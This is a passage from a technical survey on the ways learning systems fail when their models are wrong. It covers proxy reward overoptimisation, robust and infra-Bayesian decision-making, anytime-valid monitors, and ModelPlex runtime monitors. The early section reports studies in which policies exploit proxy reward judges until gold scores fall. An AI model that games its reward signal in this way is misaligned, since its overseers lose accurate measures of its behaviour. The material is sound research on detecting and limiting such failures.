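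$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further from the base model cannot raise this limit, so developers should let $K$ grow only with that logarithm.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they selected the answer it scored highest from samples of up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score reached at any sample size. As they increased the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, this peak closely followed the predicted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

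The theory leaves out part of the problem by assuming that rewards have light tails and, in its proof, that the proxy is the correct average reward given the data. Under these assumptions, optimising the proxy too hard wastes effort but does no harm. The gold score can fall only if the proxy is wrong in some other way.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a proxy reward can be more accurate on fixed data yet train worse policies. They trained language models to judge which of two stories a 32-billion-parameter gold model would prefer. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but when the judges served as the reward for training story-writing policies, the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of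 eight matched comparisons.

The policy that learned from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. Given that gap, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its final version. The judge agreed with the gold model on 83% of the fixed test pairs. An untrained judge agreed on only 60%, but the policy that learned from it finished slightly higher, at 542.

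Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judges also differed in their training method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same pattern in a comparison of three reward models, each of which chose the best of up to 405 answers. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest.

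All these experiments treat the gold model's preferences as the truth. Aouad and colleagues also generated their noisy comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the assumed form of human choice was exactly right. The curves therefore show what happens when a proxy learns imperfectly from a judge whose preferences are correct. If human raters mistake confidence for correctness, even a proxy that reproduced their judgments perfectly would reward confident mistakes, and the scores of a gold model trained on the same judgments would not reveal the problem.

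## Replacing single models with sets of models

The reward learners in the previous section went wrong when their model of people gave some choice the wrong probability. Every complete model runs this risk because it has to assign a probability to every possible event, including those its designers know nothing about. An alternative is to describe only the part of the world the designers understand, allow every probability distribution that fits the description, and look for actions that do well enough under all of them. Verifiers do something similar when they use over-approximate world models, and planners and learners can too.

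### Planning for the worst transition

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of decisions made in sequence. In each state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. In 2005, Garud Iyengar published a *robust* version of this model, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. It replaces each transition distribution with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P(s,a)$. The planner imagines an opponent, usually called nature, who picks the worst distribution in the set at every step. The best guaranteed value then satisfies a worst-case form of the Bellman equation:

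$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

A computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 90% and otherwise to a state worth nothing. If the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 of this one, the worst of these distributions moves five percentage points of probability to the worthless state, and the average falls from 90 to 85.

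The policy earns at least $V$ if the true distributions are in the sets, and this guarantee weakens gradually as they move outside. Suppose that at every state and action, some member of the set is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution. Together, those members form a model that the guarantee covers, so the policy earns at least $V$ under that model. The simulation lemma then bounds how much less the policy can earn in the real world, and this bound goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

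The equation assumes that nature can choose separately at every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. This can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose a drone flies ten legs, alternately east and west, in a steady wind that may blow east or west, and has a 10% chance of crashing on each leg with a headwind and none with a tailwind. It meets a headwind on five legs in either case, so the chance of a crash is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. A rectangular set also includes the case of a headwind on every leg, which raises the worst-case chance to 65%. The guarantee is still true, but an operator who accepts a risk of up to 50% would ground the drone unnecessarily. Dropping rectangularity would avoid this but make finding the best policy computationally hard in general.

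Designers also need a way to choose the sets. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that most work on learning in robust decision processes trains the agent in a simulator and defines the sets as balls around the simulator's predictions. This requires a simulator that is already close to the truth. They want an agent to learn the sets from the real world instead.

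### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory of such learners, *infra-Bayesianism*, since 2020. It builds on the older theory of imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of distributions. (Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members.) The *lower expectation* of a quantity $f$ is its average under the least favourable member of the credal set $K$:

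$$\underline{\mathbb E}_K[f]=\min_{P\in K}\mathbb E_P[f].$$

The *maximin rule* is to choose the action whose reward has the highest lower expectation.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability explains this for someone who values bets at their average payout, because the bets on red and black from the same urn must then be worth $100 together. A credal set can explain it. If the chance of red from the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet has a lower expectation of $40.

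A credal set can also describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains all distributions with this property, whatever they predict about the other bits. A Bayesian who puts a prior over this set gets one averaged distribution, which also makes definite predictions about the other bits. Those predictions are limited to what the Bayesian can compute, while the real bits may follow a rule that no computer could evaluate. The credal set's description is correct whether or not the rule is computable, so irreflexivity is less of an obstacle for it.

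An infra-Bayesian learner has a prior over many hypotheses, each a credal set (a set of probability distributions). It values a policy by taking the worst case within each set and averaging the results over the prior.

### A bet that always looks favourable

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game in which a Bayesian loses money by trusting a single distribution. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. The player can bet yes, bet no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

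Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer. Whatever probability he gives to yes after hearing the question, either yes or no has a chance of at least 50%. He therefore expects to gain at least $0.5\times1.1-0.5\times1=0.05$, and he bets. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's bets. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in all other cases Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His average result is

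$$\tfrac14\times1.1-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set containing every joint distribution of the answers and Omega's choice in which the four combinations of answers remain equally likely. However she bets, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question she would get wrong whenever there is one. Her worst-case expected payoff from always betting is therefore −0.475, so she declines, which is worth 0.

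The example depends on what Bob can believe and what Omega can predict. If Bob gave some probability to the hypothesis that his bets are wrong three quarters of the time whichever way he bets, he would soon stop betting. To do so, he would have to give up the assumption about cause and effect that misleads him here. If the players could use a coin toss that Omega cannot predict to choose their bets, they would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. Betting would then be worth 0.05 even in the worst case, and Ingrid should bet too.

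### Updating a credal set

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its members. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this can lead an agent to abandon a plan it had correctly judged to be best.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is blue, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't blue and bets on red or green, winning 1 if right. Before the draw, planning to bet on green is better, because that plan wins if the ball is green or blue, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. Planning to bet on red wins if the ball is red or blue, and the probability of that could be as low as 1/3.

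Now the agent learns that the ball is not blue. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, depending on the number of green balls, and the probability of green is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches. This choice no longer accounts for the good chance the agent had of winning on blue in worlds with few green balls.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps this information. Each member of the set becomes a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ a constant. It gives a reward $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update after an observation $L$ as

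$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big),$$

where $L$ is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and $g$ is the agent's total reward. The update removes the histories that did not happen but adds their expected reward to the constant. A rescaling step follows, so that a certain reward of 1 is again worth 1.

In the urn example, let $q$ be the probability of green. After the agent learns that the ball is not blue, the remaining weights are 1/3 for red and $q$ for green, which need no rescaling here, and the constant is $2/3-q$, the expected reward from blue. Betting on green is worth $q+2/3-q=2/3$ for every $q$. Betting on red is worth $1-q$, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan of betting on green. If blue had paid nothing, the constants would be zero and the agent would prefer red both before and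 after the draw. The update therefore depends on the agent's rewards as well as on the evidence, unlike Bayes' rule.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

The strongest results about learning with credal sets concern *regret*, the shortfall compared with a benchmark. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), the journal version of the 2024 work, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among arms. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and in each round nature can pick any distribution from it, based on everything that has happened so far. The benchmark is the reward that the best arm guarantees in the worst case, which is the most that someone who knew the credal sets but not nature's choices could count on.

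One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. On average, a constant number of residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, but the split between the two may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. The learner has to discover the total but doesn't have to predict the split. It is judged against the light setting that gives the shortest waiting times under the worst split.

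Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis:

1. Of the hypotheses not yet ruled out, take the one that guarantees the highest reward.
2. Play the best arm under that hypothesis repeatedly, and average the outcomes.
3. Once the average is informative enough, rule out the hypotheses that conflict with it, and start again.

With high probability the true hypothesis is never ruled out, so the chosen hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent receives about the reward that hypothesis guarantees. If they don't, the agent learns something, and this can happen only a limited number of times. For hypotheses that fix linear combinations of the average outcomes, as in the traffic example, the regret after $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so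 the average regret per round goes to zero.

The constant in front of $\sqrt N$ depends on the dimension and geometry of the credal sets, and some sets are much harder to learn. For a family of hypotheses that state inequalities, Kosoy proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the arms. This is $N^{0.9}$ when $D=21$. Engineers' partial knowledge is often an inequality, such as a minimum braking force.

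Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems, including robust decision processes whose uncertainty sets the agent has to learn. Their estimation method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor who profits when the market's forecast falls outside that hypothesis's credal set. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. This bettor is necessary because a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if an arm yields 0.8 and the hypothesis guarantees only that it yields at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

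For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The benchmark is the best policy's worst-case value under the true sets, which in this setting is at most 1 per episode. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the new expression comes to 0.16 per episode after a million episodes, so the bound is informative only for very long runs of very small problems. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient.

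In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a computationally tractable case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, and every hypothesis states linear equations that link an arm to its average outcome. They had a polynomial-time learner with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved this to $\sqrt T$. But the problem becomes NP-hard if the ball of outcomes is replaced by a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes. Unless P = NP, this rules out an efficient general method for an ordinary kind of problem.

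### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no state that carries over from one choice to the next. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In one test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that each probability is at a particular end of its range, and some of these agents choose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

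They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but it does not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead plans for the worst case. The Bayesian agents below choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

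| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most catastrophes when risky worlds were common, but led to about a hundred times the Bayesian's regret when such worlds were rare. In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

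This comparison does not strictly test misspecification, because the Bayesian with the bad prior still gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so its model class contained the truth. A moderately cautious Bayesian would also have avoided the trap. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe, which lowers its expected reward by 10. If $q$ is the probability of a risky world, the arm with the higher reward when there is no catastrophe has an expected reward of about $0.7-10q$, and the other arm has 0.3. An agent that knows which arm is which will therefore choose the other arm whenever $q$ is above 4%.

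### How much realizability remains

Kosoy and Pathak state that their class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis need only be a partial description, which is a much weaker requirement than ordinary realizability. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Its designers can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but they can offer only a set of possibilities for the people around it. It is far easier to find a true statement about what those people might do than an exact model of them.

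Designers can always make the class realizable by adding the set of all distributions as a hypothesis, because it is true in every world. But under that hypothesis every action could bring the worst possible reward, so an agent can have zero regret against it and still perform terribly. A true hypothesis is useful only if it also excludes enough bad outcomes.

Designers can widen sets that are slightly too narrow. Appel and Kosoy do this for a technical purpose, replacing each set with the set of all distributions close to one of its members. If the true distribution is always within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of a set, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then widening the set by $\varepsilon$ makes it contain the true distribution and lowers the reward it guarantees by at most $\varepsilon$ per round. The guarantee therefore degrades gracefully, but someone has to know $\varepsilon$,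 and the wider sets may be harder to learn.

Widening a set too far can defeat its purpose. In the trap experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better arm because only that arm could be trapped. If its set had also included worlds in which the other arm is trapped, the worst-case value would have been $0.7-10=-9.3$ for the better arm and $0.3-10=-9.7$ for the other. The agent would then have chosen the better arm, which is the trapped one in every risky world of the experiment. If it could also decline to play for a reward of 0, it would never play, even if almost every world were safe.

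Ordinary risks raise a similar problem. Suppose an action gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. Its worst-case expected value is positive only if the credal set limits the chance of failure to less than about 1%. After 100 trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on that chance is still 3%, so a cautious agent would refuse to act. The agent would need about 300 trials without a failure before it acted, even if the real chance were one in a million.

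Kosoy defends worst-case planning on the grounds that stronger benchmarks often cannot be met. In some robust decision processes, an agent judged against the best policy in hindsight must incur regret that grows exponentially with episode length. Kosoy accepts a weaker notion of regret in exchange for weaker assumptions, and considers a good worst-case setting sufficient for problems like the traffic lights.

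Appel and Kosoy add that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis need not remain pessimistic in a favorable environment. Several partial descriptions can be true at once, and the learner's average reward will eventually be close to or above the highest value that any of them guarantees. In the test with two arms of uncertain probability, the agent of Aryal and colleagues would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept yielding more, because it had only one hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary might be using arm 1 as a lure. A learner whose class also included "arm 1 yields at least 0.6 on average" could take advantage of arm 1 for as long as that remained true. This answers the charge of excessive pessimism well, provided that the designers included such a hypothesis and the learner can spare the rounds needed to confirm it.

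For safety, the accidents during those rounds may be the more serious limitation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a round without an accident and 0 for a round with one, and the best arm has a guaranteed accident rate of at most one in a million. Over a million rounds, that arm would cause at most one accident on average. A regret of $\sqrt N$ allows a thousand more, even before constants and logarithmic factors. The theorems also assume that each round or episode begins normally whatever happened in the last one, so they do not cover irreversible accidents.

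## Detecting that the model class is wrong

If an accident is irreversible, someone has to notice the error in the model before the accident happens. How early they can notice it depends on what the system measures and how much margin it has left. A Bayesian learner's own probabilities are little help in detecting the error.

### Why a posterior gives no warning

Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the hypotheses in the class so that they add up to 1. If every hypothesis predicted the data a million times worse than it should have, the rescaling cancels that factor. The learner with two wrong coins could therefore become almost certain of one of them.

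Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, for a Bayesian learner, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known." They add that a learner whose model class omits the truth still assigns zero probability to ever seeing data that would mislead it.

One could add a "none of the above" hypothesis, but it would have to assign a probability to the data, and it is unclear what that should be. If it treats all sequences of $n$ coin flips as equally likely, it gives each a probability of $2^{-n}$, as the fair-coin hypothesis does, so adding it would never reveal that a coin alternates. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that adding a catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially. In Bobu and colleagues' robot, the parameter $\beta$ gave a partial warning that the model class was wrong, but it couldn't show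 whether the class lacked the right reward or the person was careless.

### Comparing the data with simulations

A *posterior predictive check* tests the model class without an alternative hypothesis. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a dataset the same size as the real one, and computes a summary of the simulated data. The analyst repeats this many times and checks whether the same summary of the real data is typical of the simulated ones.

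Whether a check detects that the model class is wrong depends on which summary of the data it uses. After 100 flips of an alternating coin, the learner with 101 possible biases has settled near 50%. The data contain 50 heads, as the model predicts, but they also contain 99 switches between heads and tails, while the simulations typically give between 40 and 60.

A check can also reject a hypothesis that the posterior strongly favours. In the earlier guardrail example, the learner was still almost certain of theory A after about ten accidents, even though A greatly understated the accident rate. The learner's predictive distribution gives ten or more accidents a probability of about $10^{-18}$, so a check on the number of accidents would expose the error at once.

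*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general way to choose which checks to run, and recommends ones likely to fail if the model would mislead on the questions that matter most. Gelman and Shalizi likewise want to find the particular errors that would spoil particular conclusions. They see little point in showing only that a model is false, since any model will fail some check given enough data. Passing a check is good evidence that an error is absent only if the error would probably have made the check fail, and statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a failed check may also give little guidance on how to build a better model.

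Control engineers have a version without probabilities, called *model invalidation*. They specify a set of models and a limit on the measurement error, then check whether any model in the set could have produced all the data. Suppose they assume that a car's brakes deliver the same deceleration every time, somewhere between 8 and 9 m/s², and that the sensor is accurate to within 0.3 m/s². Readings of 8.9 and 8.1 are each possible, but no single model could produce both, because the first requires a deceleration of at least 8.6 and the second at most 8.4. If some model does fit all the data, the engineers have learned only that the data do not contradict the set.

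### Tests that can run continuously

A safety monitor checks its data repeatedly, but a conventional test with a 1% chance of a false alarm is designed to be run once. Someone who repeats it every day as the data grow will eventually get a false alarm even if the model is right.

An *e-process* avoids this problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of play money. Before each observation, it stakes all its current wealth on a bet that will not make money on average if the model is right. In that case its wealth is a supermartingale, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$ by *Ville's inequality*, as in the proof of the harm bound for guardrails.

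With $\delta = 0.01$, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 100. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how often anyone checks it.

To test a whole class, the monitor can use a method called *universal inference*. It makes its own prediction $q$ of each observation in advance and computes

$$E_n = \frac{q(x_{1:n})}{\max_h P_h(x_{1:n})}.$$

The denominator uses the hypothesis that fits best in hindsight. If the true hypothesis is in the class, it fits no better than this one, so $E_n$ is at most what the monitor would have won by betting against the true hypothesis alone. Ville's inequality therefore still applies.

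In the alternating coin example, suppose the monitor gives the first flip even odds and then always assigns 90% probability to the next flip differing from the last. Its wealth grows by a factor of about 1.8 per flip and passes 100 after nine flips, whichever bias in the class it bets against.

The monitor has to bet on a particular kind of error, and this one would lose nearly everything on a coin that produces long runs. It can hedge by dividing its money equally among 1,000 strategies, but a single strategy must then grow its share a thousand times more to trigger the alarm. For the alternating coin, that takes only 12 more flips. Hedging helps only if one of the strategies exploits the actual error. Ramdas and colleagues also warn against bets that risk everything, because once the wealth is zero, no later evidence can restore it.

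The threshold of $1/\delta$ is sometimes higher than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower it, for example by fixing in advance how long the monitor will run.

### How long an alarm takes

Each observation raises the logarithm of the monitor's wealth by an average of at most the KL divergence between the truth and the closest hypothesis in the class. The alarm therefore takes about

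$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

observations. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that, as $\delta$ goes to zero, no test with the same limit on false alarms can be faster than this. With $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is 4.6.

| Assumed accident rate | Actual rate | Trials before the alarm | Accidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,200 | 24 |
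| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 12 million | 24 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 330,000 | 3 |

These are typical figures for a monitor that happens to bet on the right alternative. One that has to hedge takes longer.

For rare accidents, the number needed depends almost entirely on the ratio $r$ between the actual and assumed rates. It is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln r - 1 + 1/r}.$$

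Pooling data from a thousand cars would trigger the alarm a thousand times sooner, but only after about the same number of accidents. Even if the real accident rate is a thousand times the assumed one, the monitor normally can't raise an alarm before the first accident, so counting accidents cannot prevent a catastrophe when a single accident is enough to cause it.

Monitors should therefore watch for *precursors*, events or measurements that reveal the error earlier. Suppose the model also predicts near misses at a rate of one in a thousand trips, and the same fault makes both near misses and accidents ten times as frequent as predicted. A monitor that counts near misses raises the alarm after about 330 trips and three near misses. At one accident per 100,000 trips, the chance of an accident during those trips is only 0.3%.

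Measuring an intermediate quantity can reveal the fault even sooner. Suppose the car with the 8 m/s² brakes measures its deceleration at every stop, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5 m/s². If the brakes weaken to 7 m/s², each stop provides an average of 2 nats of evidence, so the alarm goes off after about three stops. The car can still stop before the wall at 7 m/s², so the engineers learn of the fault while some safety margin remains.

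A precursor can warn only of dangers that affect it, so brake measurements give no warning of a cyclist swerving into the lane. Near misses could also stay at their predicted rate while accidents became more frequent, for instance if a new kind of accident happened without near misses beforehand.

### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex to generate monitors for machines with a safety proof. Their running example is a water tank. A controller can let water in or out at up to 1 litre per second, reads the level at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and must keep the level between 0 and a maximum of $m$. ModelPlex works as follows:

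1. Engineers prove that no run of the model ever leaves the safe range.
2. The software turns the model into a question about two consecutive readings: could any run of the model lead from the first to the second?
3. A theorem prover reduces this question to simple arithmetic. This can be slow, but it happens before the machine is switched on.
4. During operation, the monitor inserts each new pair of readings into the resulting formula.
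5. If the formula is false, a fail-safe action takes over. For the tank, this is to drain it.

If $x$ and $x^+$ are consecutive readings of the level, $f$ the flow between them and $t$ the time that has passed, the formula for the tank is

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},\quad x^+ = x + ft,\quad x \ge 0,\quad x^+ \ge 0,\quad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon.$$

The ModelPlex formula can fail while the tank is only half full, for example because a leaking valve has raised the level more than the flow accounts for. Checking only whether the level is above $m$ would be simpler, but it would detect the problem only after the tank had overflowed.

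The proof that the monitor works is an induction. If every pair of consecutive readings fits the model, the whole history is a possible run of the model, and all such runs are safe by the original theorem. The proof therefore doesn't have to assume that the model is right about everything. But it only certifies the history up to the latest reading, so a leak that starts now will not show until the next one.

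Another monitor, the *controller monitor*, checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any that the verified controller would not have allowed, so the system can use an unverified controller, such as one trained by machine learning. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the command would remain safe until the next reading even if the world deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

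In a simulation of a water tank with a maximum level of 1 and readings every two seconds, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe command after four seconds. Later, an unexpected inflow of 0.05 per second began just after a reading, and the model monitor detected it two seconds later. The tank had enough room for the extra water, so draining the tank kept it safe.

A fuller tank would have overflowed. At a level of 0.9, the model allows an inflow of 0.05 per second, which would fill the tank to exactly 1 by the next reading. With the extra inflow, the level reaches 1.1, and the monitor detects the error only after the tank has overflowed. A prediction monitor that allowed for deviations of up to 0.05 per second would have permitted no inflow at 0.9. More frequent readings reduce the spare capacity the tank needs, but the monitor still needs a bound on the deviation.

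A monitor based on the ideal model would keep triggering the fail-safe, because a real sensor reading almost never equals $x + ft$ exactly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore extend the model with known limits on sensor, clock and valve errors, and prove the extended model safe. Suppose the level sensor is accurate to 0.05, the real inflow is at most 1.1 times the commanded one, and the clock may run up to 10% slow. At a reading of 0.5, the highest permitted inflow then falls from 0.25 to 0.18 per second. The new monitor tolerates errors within these limits, so it can't detect a leak whose effect stays within them.

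This kind of monitor cannot detect some sensor errors. If the sensor always reads 0.2 too low, both readings in every pair are off by the same amount, so the change between them still matches the flow. The monitor raises no alarm, and the controller fills the tank to 1.2. Detecting this error requires a second sensor or some other independent measurement.

Mitsch and Platzer also generated monitors for models of cruise control, speed-limit control, trains and a ground robot. With the newer version of their software, each controller monitor they timed took less than half a minute to generate. But they generated a prediction monitor only for the tank, which was also the only system on which they simulated the monitors. These examples show that generating monitors is practical, but they give little evidence about how often real machines would trigger the monitors.

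### Keeping several models in reserve

A monitor that rejects the only model leaves the system with nothing but its fallback. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, instead give a learning agent a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. At each step, the agent

1. drops every model that the latest observation contradicts;
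2. finds the actions that all the remaining models certify as safe;
3. lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm choose among them.

The agent is cautious at first and can take more actions as it rules models out. An active version prefers safe actions for which the models make different predictions. If, in every state, each wrong model can be shown to be wrong by some safe action, this version eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability one.

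Engineers create the candidate models by modifying an existing model and its proof together. They can add a disturbance to the equations, replace an unknown parameter with a measured value, or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle. In a simulated cruise-control task, the car's acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that changed from one episode to the next. The agent had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes and had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that used a single model.

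The safety theorem requires the candidates to include an accurate model, and the experiments include one by design. This is the realizability assumption again, applied to a list of models that engineers can extend. Suppose the candidates say that a car's brakes deliver 6, 7 or 8 m/s², but they actually deliver 5. At 20 m/s, the most cautious candidate requires 33.3 m to stop, so the agent may wait until it is that close to an obstacle before braking, but it needs 40 m. The first hard stop would contradict all three models and also cause a crash. A gentle brake test at low speed might not reveal the problem, because it may not reach the brakes' limit.

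An empty set of candidate models proves that the class is wrong. But the published algorithm permits any action that *every* remaining model certifies, so when no models remain, it permits every action. The same kind of vacuous satisfaction removed the mine-pump controller's obligations. Anyone who uses the algorithm therefore has to add a rule that starts a fallback when the set becomes empty.

### Scoring a model's predictions

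ModelPlex checks whether a transition is possible under the model. If the model assigns probabilities, almost any single transition is possible and only the long-run frequencies can be wrong. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) built monitors for this case in *Alignment Monitoring*, where "alignment" means how well a model's predictions match the system's behaviour.

Before each step, the model gives a probability distribution $y$ over the possible next states. Once the next state $x$ is known, the monitor computes a score, for example the *Brier score*,

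$$\sum_{x'}\big(y(x') - \mathbf 1\{x'=x\}\big)^2,$$

which is 0 for a confident correct prediction and 2 for a confident wrong one. The monitor then reports an interval for the model's average expected score so far. With a chosen probability such as 99%, all the intervals it ever reports are correct. This holds even if the system changes over time, although the monitor needs to observe the state fully. A good record does not guarantee that the model will predict well in future.

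A score is hard to interpret on its own, because some systems are less predictable than others. A *differential* monitor therefore compares the model with a reference model on the same observations. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight standard examples of random systems, corrupting each model in two ways. When they inverted the transition probabilities, making likely transitions unlikely, the monitor identified the true model as the better one after an average of 29 to 52 observations. When they added small random errors, this took 71 to 105 observations in five of the examples, and in the other three the result was still inconclusive after 1,000.

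A real deployment cannot use the true model as a reference, but it could use a naive guess, such as treating all possible next states as equally likely. In the three undecided examples, the corrupted model beat that guess after 113 to 129 observations. Beating a naive guess is a low standard that a wrong model can meet.

An average score is also insensitive to rare dangers. If a model puts the chance of failure at 1% and the true chance is 2%, the model's expected Brier score is worse than the true model's by only 0.0002. If the two probabilities are one in a million and one in 100,000, the expected scores differ by less than a billionth. A betting monitor is much more sensitive to these errors because it uses the ratio of the probabilities instead of their squared difference.

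Henzinger and colleagues propose a *weighted* monitor, which gives more weight to the states and transitions that matter to the safety property. In one example, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, and the predicted chance of staying safe is 90%. In reality, the system can leave the group and will eventually reach an unsafe state, so the true chance is zero. Unexpected moves within the group are harmless, but a move out of it invalidates the verification result, so the weighted monitor put most of its weight on moves out. It distinguished the wrong model from the true one sooner than the unweighted monitor did, but the engineers had to know in advance which transitions would be alarming.

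### Avoiding what the model does not know

Engineers cannot write down the model or list the important transitions for a robot that sees through cameras. The robot can instead learn a world model from recorded images and actions, and a safety filter can use this model to predict the consequences of each action.

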